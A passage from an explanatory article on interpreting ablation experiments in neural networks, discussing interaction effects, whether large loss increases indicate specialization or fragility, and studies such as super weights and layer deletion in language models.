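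Shah and colleagues tested the linear model's predictions on new random subsets. With 5 percent of the filters ablated in ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 convolution filters, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was 0.65. Adding up single ablation effects gave a correlation of 0.34. The gap was smaller in a vision transformer, where the correlations were 0.76 and 0.65. In GPT-2, which has 64,512 components and was tested on simple children's stories, the linear model's correlation was 0.89 with 1 percent of the components ablated and 0.83 with 5 percent ablated. For the language model Phi-2, tested on yes-or-no questions, the corresponding correlations were 0.66 and 0.58.

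The effects of random subsets are often close to additive if the weights come from a slightly damaged model, not the intact one. The approximation gets worse as more components are ablated. In ResNet-50, the correlation fell to 0.48 when 10 percent of the filters were ablated. Even a correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variance unexplained, and a correlation doesn't show whether the predicted changes are the right size.

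A regression that is accurate on random subsets can also be wrong about chosen ones. If each random subset contains 5 percent of the components, only about 1 in 400 contains both A and B, the redundant pair from the start of this section. The regression would give each a weight of about 0.05 nats and predict damage of about 0.1 nats from ablating both, a tenth of the true figure. This error hardly affects average accuracy because so few subsets contain both. But researchers do ablate the heads of a circuit together, and they chose those heads because they work on the same task. Gong and colleagues' experiment is an example, with additive effects in random sets and strong interactions among the name movers.

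### What the methods cost

The table counts ablated runs, each of which covers all the test prompts, or a single input in the case of the linear model.

| Method | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Single ablations | 144 for the heads of GPT-2 small |
| All pairs | 10,296 more |
| Full Möbius decomposition | About $2\times10^{43}$ |
| Exact Shapley values | About $2\times10^{43}$ |
| Estimated Shapley values | Up to 144 for each random order sampled |
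| Conditional co-ablation | 283, given three heads to start from |
| Ablation and restoration | About twice as many as for ablation alone |
| Linear model | 50,000 to 200,000 in the main experiments |

Conditional co-ablation takes little enough compute to use on larger models. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU. Measuring only the pairwise interactions between the name movers and the other heads would have taken 567 runs instead of 283 and scored 0.927 instead of 0.941, so the pairwise interactions contained most of the information about these backups.

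The linear model needs few runs relative to the number of components it covers. For ResNet-50, it used 100,000 runs, between four and five times as many as ablating each filter once would take. With a fifth of those runs, fewer than one per filter, it still predicted better than the sum of the single effects.

Researchers need these methods when they don't yet know which components belong together. To find out whether a particular group can be deleted, they can ablate the whole group in one run, and the measured loss increase will include the effects of every interaction among its members.

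## Does a larger loss increase mean a more specialized component?

An average loss increase can't show whether a component is specialized, because it depends on both how much the model relies on the component for certain inputs and how common those inputs are. Suppose a model's test text is 90 percent prose, 9 percent computer code and 1 percent chess notation. The table gives the loss increase, in nats, from ablating each of three components.

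| Component | Prose | Code | Chess notation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Component A has the largest average effect but isn't specialized at all. Component B matters only for chess notation, where its effect is four times A's. B's average effect is 1/25 of A's, the same as that of component C, which helps a little with everything.

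The difference between a component's effects on two kinds of text can rank components differently than the ratio does. Suppose ablating one head raises the loss by 1.0 nats on prose and 1.5 on code, while ablating another raises it by 0.01 and 0.10. The difference between code and prose is larger for the first head (0.5 against 0.09), but the ratio is larger for the second (10 against 1.5). The difference is more useful for predicting which abilities pruning would damage. The ratio is closer to what people usually mean by specialization, but it is unreliable when the effects are tiny.

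The tasks, rather than the component, can also make a row uneven, because the same drop in the right answer's logit raises the loss more on a task where the model was less confident of that answer.

### Selective units in image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues tested in 2018 whether the units that respond most selectively are also the most important. For each unit in three image classifiers, they computed a class selectivity index,

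$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activity on all the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero and measured the rise in test loss. In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, selectivity had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with the rise in loss. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed no relation. They suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance,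 and that studying a network by focusing on such units could be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) broke the average down by class in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. One of their networks, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, has a unit that responds to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. A 23-point fall in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points.

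Across the network, removing more selective units also lowered overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it lowered accuracy on the most affected class more. In the last convolutional layer, removing a single unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points for more than half the units.

Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because each class had only 200 test images. If an ablation changed one prediction in ten at random, half for the better and half for the worse, the worst class would typically lose 6 or 7 points. Chance can't easily explain a loss of 23 points, though, or the 50 points that the waterfall class lost when one unit was removed. The damaged classes also made sense. For example, that unit responds to waterfalls, and removing it also lowered accuracy on fountains and hot springs.

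Ablation removes a unit from a network that has already learned to use it, so these experiments don't show that a network needs selective units. Leavitt and Morcos made this point in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) and also attributed some of the conflicting results from single ablations to redundancy between units. Instead of ablating units, they added a term to the training loss that discouraged class selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks didn't need to learn selectivity, and learning it sometimes made them worse. So a trained network can rely on a specialist for one class even though a network without specialists would have done equally well.

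### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they infer the function of a brain area from an injury. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion methods, gives the standard terms. If a lesion impairs function A but not function B, the result is a dissociation. If a lesion elsewhere impairs B but not A, the two results together are a double dissociation.

Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) describes a well-known example from reading. Patient KT could read all regular and made-up words, but only 47 percent of irregular ones. Patient WB could read 90 percent of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many researchers took this as evidence for two separate systems, one that applies pronunciation rules and one that looks words up.

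A single dissociation is weaker evidence because one task may just be easier to disrupt. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* raises the same concern about experiments that disrupt brain activity with magnetic pulses, where the control task may be less sensitive than the main one. A double dissociation helps, but only if it has the right form. These made-up scores show two forms:

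| Pattern | Lesion A, task 1 | Lesion A, task 2 | Lesion B, task 1 | Lesion B, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource artefact | 80% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Full crossover | 90% | 30% | 30% | 90% |

In both rows, task 1 has the higher score after lesion A and task 2 has the higher score after lesion B. But in the top row, lesion B leaves lower scores on both tasks. Bullinaria explains that a single shared resource can produce this pattern. Task 1 might hold up well until most of the resource is gone and then collapse, while task 2 declines steadily. This explanation doesn't work for the bottom row, because lesion B lowers the task 1 score more than lesion A does, while lesion A lowers the task 2 score more.

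For ablations, this means comparing different components on the same task, as well as the same component on different tasks. Suppose that ablating head A raises the loss on code more than ablating head B does, while ablating head B raises the loss on prose more. If code were easier to disrupt, ablating either head would have a larger effect on code, but that wouldn't explain why head B has a larger effect than head A on prose. A harsher replacement value for one head wouldn't explain the pattern either, if harsher replacements raise the loss on both tasks.

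Even a full crossover doesn't show that a network has a separate module for each task. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that Plaut trained in 1995 to map written words to their meanings. Some of its connections ran forward and others were recurrent, feeding activity back. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones, so they benefited more from the recurrent connections. Damaging the forward connections therefore hurt performance more on abstract words, and damaging the recurrent connections hurt it more on concrete words. Concrete words did depend more on the recurrent connections, but it would be wrong to infer that those connections handled only concrete words.

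The psychologist Nick Chater concluded that researchers can't rely on double dissociation as a general principle for inferring cognitive structure, and that they have to judge each case on its merits. The same seems true of ablations.

Chance can also produce an apparent double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations were only the tails of a bell curve. The risk is high in large models, where a researcher can ablate every head and report the most striking pair. Suppose 1,000 heads are equally useful for two tasks, and the measured difference between the tasks varies across heads only because of normally distributed noise. The most extreme head in each direction would typically be more than three standard deviations from the average. Choosing the heads on one half of the data and measuring them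 on the other, as Huang did for the copying task, removes this bias.

### The microprocessor study

A real difference between tasks can still give a false idea of what a part does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console. Engineers already know how this chip works, so the conclusions could be checked. Jonas and Kording removed each of the chip's 3,510 transistors, one at a time, and tested whether the chip could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

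Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these stopped only Donkey Kong when removed, so by the usual reasoning they would be "Donkey Kong transistors".

Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that aren't specific to any game. A transistor can appear specific to one game if only that game, of the three tested, needs its operation to start. It might no longer appear specific if a fourth game were tested. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation, because the failures could then have been linked to that operation.

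The chip is an imperfect analogy for a neural network. Engineers designed the chip from general-purpose parts, whereas training can shape a component around whatever the data contains, so a network may well have one that serves mostly chess notation. The chip also lacks the redundancy that lets many networks survive the loss of a part. But the mistake doesn't depend on these differences. An ablation can show that a component matters more for one tested task than for the others, but not what the component computes or whether the pattern would extend to other tasks.

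### Six tasks in five language models

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani measured the specificity of circuits in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, finding an object's colour in a short passage, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

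For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much every unit contributed to the right answer and kept the top 10 percent. A task's circuit consisted of the units kept for at least half of the prompts. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks and once with individual MLP neurons. They estimated the contributions with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG averages gradients along a path between the original prompt and an altered one. RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total contribution as it passes back from layer to layer.

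Li and Subramani then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. Removing any large set of units does some damage, so they compared the result with a matched random control, a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of units of each type:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy without the control set}-\text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

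High necessity means that the circuit matters more than a random set does. It says nothing about specialization, since a circuit that every task needs would also score highly. Li and Subramani therefore compared circuits on the same task. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ from ablating task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap is

$$\text{gap}_A=\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

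For example, if ablating the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 80 points and ablating the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 50 on average, the gap is 30 points. The table shows averages over all models and tasks.

| Units | Method | Necessity (zeros) | Gap with zeros (points) | Gap with means (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
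| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The circuits with the highest necessity were the least specific. Ablating the heads and MLP blocks selected with EAP-IG for a task hurt performance on that task a lot, but ablating those selected for a different task hurt it almost as much. Neuron circuits were much more specific under both zero and mean ablation.

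Overlap between the circuits explains much of the difference. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared on average 56 percent of their combined heads and MLP blocks, so ablating either one removed many of the same components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three heads appeared in all six circuits. One of those heads was an attention sink, which sent 7.9 times as much attention to the start of the text as to the body of the prompt. Changing the estimation method altered a circuit more than changing the task did, since the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23 percent of their components.

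To check whether overlap was hiding some specialized components, Li and Subramani compared circuits in pairs and separately ablated the components unique to each. For most tasks, ablating these components damaged other tasks at least as much as their own. The exception was addition, where ablating the unique components removed 95 percent of the accuracy on that task and 25 percent on the others. But addition was the only one of the six tasks that required arithmetic, so the experiment can't show whether these components are specific to addition or serve arithmetic in general.

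Some circuits have no properly matched control, which affects their necessity scores. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, so no random set outside the circuit can match its composition. Some of the high necessity of such circuits may come from the general damage from ablating MLP blocks. The specificity gap doesn't have this problem because it compares circuits with one another.

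The gap depends on accuracy, however, which can't fall below zero. If ablating either of two circuits leaves the model unable to answer any question correctly, the gap is zero, even if one ablation raises the loss far more than the other. This could easily happen with circuits that contain most of a model's MLP blocks, so the gap of 0.7 points is weaker evidence against specialization than it looks. Measuring the loss on the right answer would distinguish the two ablations.

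Accuracy can also miss damage at the other end of the scale. Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect object identification didn't change accuracy on that task. Li and Subramani also ablated sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, and the results suggest one possible reason. Ablating the 256 features that at least half of the prompts shared left accuracy at 100 percent, but ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A task-level circuit leaves out these prompt-specific features, however specialized they are. It probably leaves out many specialized neurons too, since the shared neurons covered only about 4 percent of a typical prompt's circuit.

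Specificity is also a matter of degree. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating a task's own neurons or features removed all of the accuracy on addition, and 55 to 72 percent of it on the colour task and the two ARC tasks. Ablating another task's neurons or features still removed 26 to 31 percent on these four tasks. The difference between these effects also depends on which tasks are compared. The two halves of ARC have overlapping neuron circuits, so including both makes each look less specific. Li and Subramani didn't test longer, multi-step tasks or models above 4 billion parameters.

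### Wrong answers as evidence

The wrong answers a model gives after an ablation can be more informative than the size of the loss increase. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for groups of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B that were active together. When asked for the capital of China, the intact model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 percent. After they ablated a group of features associated with China, the top answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome. After they ablated a group associated with capital cities, the top answers were "the", "China" and "Beijing", with "Beijing" at 6.4 percent.

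Both ablations made the right answer much less likely, so both would raise the loss considerably. But the model still named capitals without the first group and still produced words related to China without the second, which amounts to a double dissociation on a single prompt.

Part of the pattern comes from selection, because Deng and colleagues chose the groups for this task by looking for ablations that changed the answers this way. Their later tests, on prompts with new wording, are better evidence. When they ablated one country's features and strengthened another's, the model gave the second country's answer 96 percent of the time, averaged over questions about capitals, currencies and languages.

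### Sensitivity to a component's weights

Ablation makes one large change to a component's output. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) instead made many small changes to a component's weights and measured how much the loss rose on average. Their model had about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, without MLP blocks.

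Let $v$ be the weights of one head and $v^*$ their trained values, with all other weights fixed. The method samples new weights with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-n\beta\,\ell(v)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|v-v^*\|^2\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on $n$ samples of text. The first term favours weights with a low loss, and the second keeps them near their trained values. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of each. The estimate of the coefficient is then

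$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(v)]-\ell(v^*)\big).$$

If moving a single weight by $w$ raises the loss by $cw^2$, the estimate is $n\beta c/(2n\beta c+\gamma)$. With the paper's settings, $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$, this is 0.12 for $c=1$, 0.38 for $c=10$ and 0.48 for $c=100$. A steeper loss gives a higher value, but one direction never contributes more than 0.5. A head therefore gets a high total only if the loss is sensitive to many independent changes in its weights.

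The coefficient therefore measures complexity, and neither a high value nor a large ablation effect means that a component is specialized. At the end of training, heads that performed a simple function, such as continuing a repeated sequence, had low values. In the second layer, the heads with high values had memorized many common phrases.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues found signs of specialization when they changed the text on which they measured the loss. The two induction heads in the second layer, 1:6 and 1:7, had nearly identical coefficients on the training text, but head 1:6 had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. This suggested that head 1:6 was partly specialized in patterns common in code. An ablation supported this, since the predictions that worsened most without head 1:6 tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

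They also compared the coefficient with zero, mean and resample ablation over the course of training. At the end of training, resample ablation ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the coefficient. The coefficient more clearly separated head 1:6 and head 0:5, which attends to the current token, from the other heads, while ablation more clearly showed that head 0:0 behaved unusually for much of training, when it attended mainly to spaces.

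This comparison isn't evidence that the coefficient detects specialization better than ablation does, because it averaged ablation effects over one dataset, whereas the difference between the two induction heads appeared when the dataset changed. Ablating both heads on code and on ordinary text might have revealed that difference too, with less computation. In practice, nobody knows the coefficient's true value in a transformer, and Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust the order of their estimates more than the numbers themselves. Still, agreement between the two methods is useful because they disturb the model in such different ways. If a head looks specialized under both, an unnatural replacement value is less likely to be the reason.

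### What would support a claim of specialization

Suppose that a researcher suspects that head A is specialized in code. These loss increases, in nats, would be good evidence:

| Intervention | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate head A | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Size-matched null for head A | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Ablate head B | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Size-matched null for head B | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Head A matters more for code and head B matters more for prose, which is a full crossover. The nulls rule out the possibility that predictions about code are just fragile at head A's location. If the null for head A had raised the loss on code by 0.38 nats, that fragility could have explained nearly all of the apparent specialization.

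The researcher could also measure the logit margin to see whether the difference between code and prose comes from the model's confidence. If the text has no clear alternative answer, they could instead compare only tokens to which the intact model gave similar probabilities.

How narrow the claim can be depends on the comparison tasks. Code differs from prose in its punctuation, its indentation and how often it repeats names, among other things. Head A might help with any repetitive text. Ablating it on song lyrics and on code without repeated names would distinguish this from a specialization in code.

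A small effect on code wouldn't rule out specialization, because another head might do the same job. Ablating head A together with its likely backups on both code and prose would test for that. If the joint effect is large on code and small on prose, the group is specialized even though ablating any one of its heads alone has little effect.

A claim about what the head computes needs a prediction about new inputs. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues tested such a prediction for head 1:5. Many of the tokens whose loss rose most without the head were closing brackets. They then wrote artificial sentences with parentheses and replaced the head's output with its mean, and the loss rose sharply. Adding matching sentences without parentheses would make the test stronger, since ablating a head that specializes in closing brackets should have little effect on their loss.

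## Does a larger loss increase mean a more fragile model?

A model can be fragile in two senses. It may get much of its performance from a few components, so that losing one of them does great harm. Or almost any change to its activations or weights may do harm. An engineer who wants to compress the model can handle the first problem by leaving the few important components alone, but that doesn't help with the second.

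The two senses need different experiments. For concentration, let $D_{\text{top}}(k)$ be the loss increase from ablating the $k$ most important components together, and $D_{\text{random}}(k)$ the average increase from ablating $k$ random ones. Function is concentrated if $D_{\text{top}}(k)$ is far larger than $D_{\text{random}}(k)$ for small $k$. General sensitivity is

$$S(\epsilon)=\mathbb{E}\big[L(h+\epsilon u)-L(h)\big],$$

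the average loss increase from adding a vector of length $\epsilon$ in a random direction $u$ to the activations $h$ at a random place in the network.

One large ablation effect establishes neither. At best, it gives a value of $D_{\text{top}}(1)$ without a $D_{\text{random}}(1)$ to compare it with, and it doesn't show how much an unrelated disturbance would have raised the loss.

### Two heads with the same effect

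In an invented example, ablating either of two heads raises a model's average loss by 0.05 nats. The size-matched null is an unrelated disturbance of the same size and at the same place as the ablation.

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Where the loss rises | By 1 nat on 5% of tokens | By 0.05 nats on every token |
| Average loss increase | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loss increase from the null | 0.005 | 0.045 |

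Head A's null does only a tenth of the damage, so most of the harm came from what the ablation removed, not from how far it moved the residual stream. The harm also falls on one token in twenty, where the right token's probability drops to 37 percent of its former value. This pattern supports the view that the model depends on head A for a particular job. For head B, the null does nine tenths of the damage, which suggests that later layers are sensitive to any change at that location. (This doesn't rule out that the model uses head B's output.)

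Adding noise of several sizes at head B would test this interpretation. For small random noise, the average loss increase grows roughly with the square of the noise size, so an increase of 0.045 nats would become about 0.011 at half the size and 0.18 at double. Similar curves at many other locations would suggest that the model is generally sensitive. If the loss barely rose at the other locations even with the larger noise, only this location would be sensitive.

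Ablating head A together with similar heads is more informative. Suppose that ablating three similar heads doesn't raise the loss while A is intact, but ablating them along with A raises the loss on the affected tokens by 3 nats, compared with 1 nat for ablating A alone. Those heads were then making up for part of A's absence, and the job is less concentrated in A than it seemed. If the increase stays at 1 nat, they do little to make up for A's absence.

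Ablating random heads shows whether the effects of ablating A and B are unusually large. If ablating ten random heads raises the loss by 0.5 nats on average, A and B are ordinary heads in a model whose loss rises whichever head is removed. If the average increase is 0.02 nats, both are exceptional.

Head A may also be specialized. Specialization depends on which inputs a component serves, and concentration on how many components can do the same job. If only one head can process chess notation, that head is specialized and the model is fragile on chess. Three interchangeable chess heads would be just as specialized, but the model could still process chess notation after losing any one of them. A component that the model needs for every input can also be a single point of failure without being specialized.

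### One weight in seven billion

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found an extreme example of such a general-purpose point of failure. They set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero and compared the result with zeroing 7,000 other weights, the largest in the model. (Changing a weight isn't strictly an ablation, but it raises the same question.)

| Llama-7B | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Loss increase (nats) | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
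|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.67 | | 70.1% |
| One "super weight" zeroed | 1,211 | 5.36 | 35.1% |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 6.08 | 0.07 | 69.2% |
| Super weight zeroed, its large activation restored | 721 | 4.84 | 50.1% |

A real model can be fragile in one sense but not the other. Removing one particular weight from Llama-7B severely damages the model, but removing thousands of others has little effect.

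The super weight is in the output matrix of an early MLP block. It amplifies an already large activation, and the resulting entry in the residual stream is extremely large and stays the same size through all later layers. Zeroing the weight shrinks the entry by 75 percent and shifts the model's predictions towards very common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent. Without the super weight, the most likely next word is "the", at 9.0 percent.

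Restoring the large activation recovered about 43 percent of the lost accuracy but removed only about a tenth of the loss increase, so the share of the harm that seems to pass through that activation depends on the metric. Yu and colleagues also multiplied the weight by factors from 0 to 3 and found that making it somewhat larger slightly improved accuracy, so the model depends on the weight being large but not on its exact value.

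In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment in five models, zeroing between one and six weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. Perplexity rose sharply in all five. In OLMo-1B, the loss rose by 8.2 nats and accuracy on easy science questions fell from 60.6 to 27.0 percent, close to guessing. In the larger OLMo-7B, the loss rose slightly more, by 8.4 nats, but accuracy fell much less, from 73.3 to 60.5 percent.

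Zeroing the two largest weights had no measurable effect in five further models. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse doesn't occur in all language models, but the experiment can't establish that because they chose the weights by size. Yu and colleagues had looked for spikes in the activations instead, and Llama-7B's super weight isn't its largest weight. The five models may have super weights that a search by size misses.

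Something similar happens in mixture-of-experts models, which replace an MLP block with many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pruning a handful of experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B or DeepSeek-R1 led to repetitive output and a loss of reasoning ability. In one test, pruning three other experts raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71. The same influential experts stood out on English, Chinese, mathematics and code, so they don't seem to specialize in one subject.

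Training other weights can compensate for the loss of the super weight. According to a forum post, *Superweight Surgery*, training a small patch to one row of the damaged matrix in OLMo-1B recovered about 93 percent of the lost performance, and the patch worked through a different, more distributed mechanism than the original weight. The model is fragile because it has no such mechanism in place when the weight is removed.

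### Removing whole layers

Removing a whole middle layer often does less damage than removing one of these early weights. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), deleting the first layer seriously harmed a transformer, while deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models typically kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy, but deleting the first layer was again catastrophic. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

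Lad and colleagues suspect that the first layer works as an extension of the token embedding, which every later layer depends on. They attribute the robustness of the middle layers partly to residual connections, which let information bypass any one layer.

The placement of normalization probably matters too. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) cites evidence that up to half the layers of some models are dispensable, and traces this to a design in which each component takes a normalized copy of the residual stream as input but adds its output to the unnormalized stream. The stream grows with depth. If every layer added a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the stream would have length $\sqrt n$ after $n$ layers. The fifth layer's addition would be half as long as the stream it was added to, and the 65th layer's only an eighth as long. Deleting the 65th layer would therefore disturb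 later layers much less than deleting the fifth would.

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) proposes Keel, a model that changes where normalization happens. Deleting one of Keel's early layers raises perplexity more than deleting the corresponding layer of a standard model. The paper treats this as an advantage, a sign that fewer layers are redundant. A larger ablation effect can thus mean that a model makes better use of its parts, although losing one also does more harm. Large standard models can also be very sensitive to losing a single layer. In the 80-layer models Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, removing one of the first few layers pushed perplexity above 10,000.

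Robustness also depends on the task. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed single layers from three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Summarization scores stayed largely stable, while some removals sharply lowered scores in mathematics and coding. One likely reason is that errors accumulate over a long answer. If a solution needs 50 correct steps, lowering the probability of success at each step from 0.99 to 0.97 lowers the probability that the whole solution is correct from 61 to 22 percent. A small rise in average loss can therefore come with a large drop in accuracy on a long task.

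Within a layer, the loss increase can be concentrated on very few tokens. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed the most heavily weighted active experts in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. With seven experts removed, the median loss increase was below 0.02 nats in every layer tested. But in the last layer, the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats on 5 percent of tokens, while the cutoff for the top 5 percent in the other layers was 0.7 nats or less. Like head A, those experts were needed for only a minority of tokens.

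Whether a layer counts as redundant also depends on the test. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) compared two alternatives to deletion: *replacement*, which copies one layer's weights over another's, and *interchange*, which swaps the positions of two layers. Both tests measure how much the predictions change, but only replacement removes one layer's computation. In Qwen3-8B, deleting layers chosen by replacement did several times more damage than deleting layers chosen by interchange. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests worked about equally well for choosing layers. The location of redundancy also varies between models. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) finds similar layers clustered together in some model families and spread across the whole depth in others.

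### Comparing different models

Lad and colleagues found GPT-2 more robust to layer deletion than Pythia. One reason they suggest is that GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which probably increases redundancy. The other is layer size. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters across 48 layers, while Pythia-1.4B has about as many across 24, so deleting a Pythia layer removes roughly twice as much of the model.

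The loss increase can depend on the model's initial confidence, its capacity for self-repair, and the scale of its activations, as well as component size. For example, removing a vector of length 2 changes a residual stream of length 10 by a much larger proportion than one of length 100.

These problems affect the hybrid models in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*. The table shows the loss on WikiText-2 after removing every copy of one mechanism.

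| Model | Removed | Loss before and after | Increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 18 linear-attention layers | 2.03 → 12.50 | 10.47 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 6 ordinary attention layers | 2.03 → 6.44 | 4.41 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | State-space path in all 36 blocks | 1.73 → 5.69 | 3.96 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Attention path in all 36 blocks | 1.73 → 2.88 | 1.15 |

Qwen3.5's much larger loss increase doesn't show that it is more fragile than Falcon, because removing a Qwen3.5 layer also removes its MLP block, whereas Falcon's MLP blocks keep running. The paper warns against comparing the sizes of the effects for this reason. Within Qwen3.5, removing the linear-attention layers raises the loss more than removing the ordinary-attention layers, but it also removes three times as many layers. Per layer, the increase is about 0.6 nats for linear attention and 0.7 for ordinary attention, though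 the effects of removing individual layers needn't add up to the total.

In the paper's control, each of five trials removed six random layers from Qwen3.5. In the four trials that kept layer 0, perplexity averaged 350, so removing random layers did less damage than removing the six attention layers, which gave 625. The fifth trial removed layer 0 and gave a perplexity of 204,370. This raised the average across all five trials to 41,154, which would make the attention layers look unusually dispensable.

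The same trial distorts the comparison between architectures. Removing six random layers multiplied perplexity by about 5,400 in Qwen3.5 and by about 641,000 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary transformer that also has 24 layers. The paper cautiously interprets this 119-fold gap as a sign that the hybrid, Qwen3.5, tolerates layer removal better. Without the trial that removed layer 0, Qwen3.5's multiple would have been about 46, so one random draw raised it 117-fold. Averaging the losses instead of the perplexities would make the result less dependent on a single trial, and removing the same layer positions from both models would make the comparison fairer.

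With 18 random layers removed, both models had average perplexities above a million. Both have vocabularies of fewer than 300,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a lower perplexity. Differences at that level reflect how confidently wrong the damaged models are, and are weak evidence of how well the models withstand moderate damage.

Comparing two versions of the same model avoids many of these problems. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* tests Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a version fine-tuned on medical text on 1,495 multiple-choice questions about medical terms. Zeroing head 24 in layer 17 lowered the general model's accuracy by 6.49 points from 76.05 percent, and the medical version's by 7.29 points from 74.10 percent. The paper takes the larger drop as a sign that the medical version "relies more heavily" on the head.

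The ablation reduced the general model's right answers by a net 97 and the medical version's by 109, so the difference of 0.80 points is 12 questions. If the changes in the two models were unrelated, this difference would have a standard error of at least 14 questions. The standard error would be smaller if the ablation affected the same questions in both models, but the evidence that the medical version relies more on the component would still be weak.

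The difference could also arise because the medical version is more sensitive to ablation in general. The paper ablated ten random components one at a time in each model, and the largest drop was 0.20 points in the general model and 0.40 in the medical version. On a second task, deciding whether a word is jargon, the largest drops were 0.23 and 1.10 points. These samples are also small, but the medical version had the larger maximum drop on both tasks. The head's direct contribution doesn't suggest a bigger role after fine-tuning, since by itself the head picks the right definition 75.5 percent of the time in the general model and 70.9 percent in the medical version. There is good evidence, though, that this head matters far more than the random components in both models.

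### What training changes

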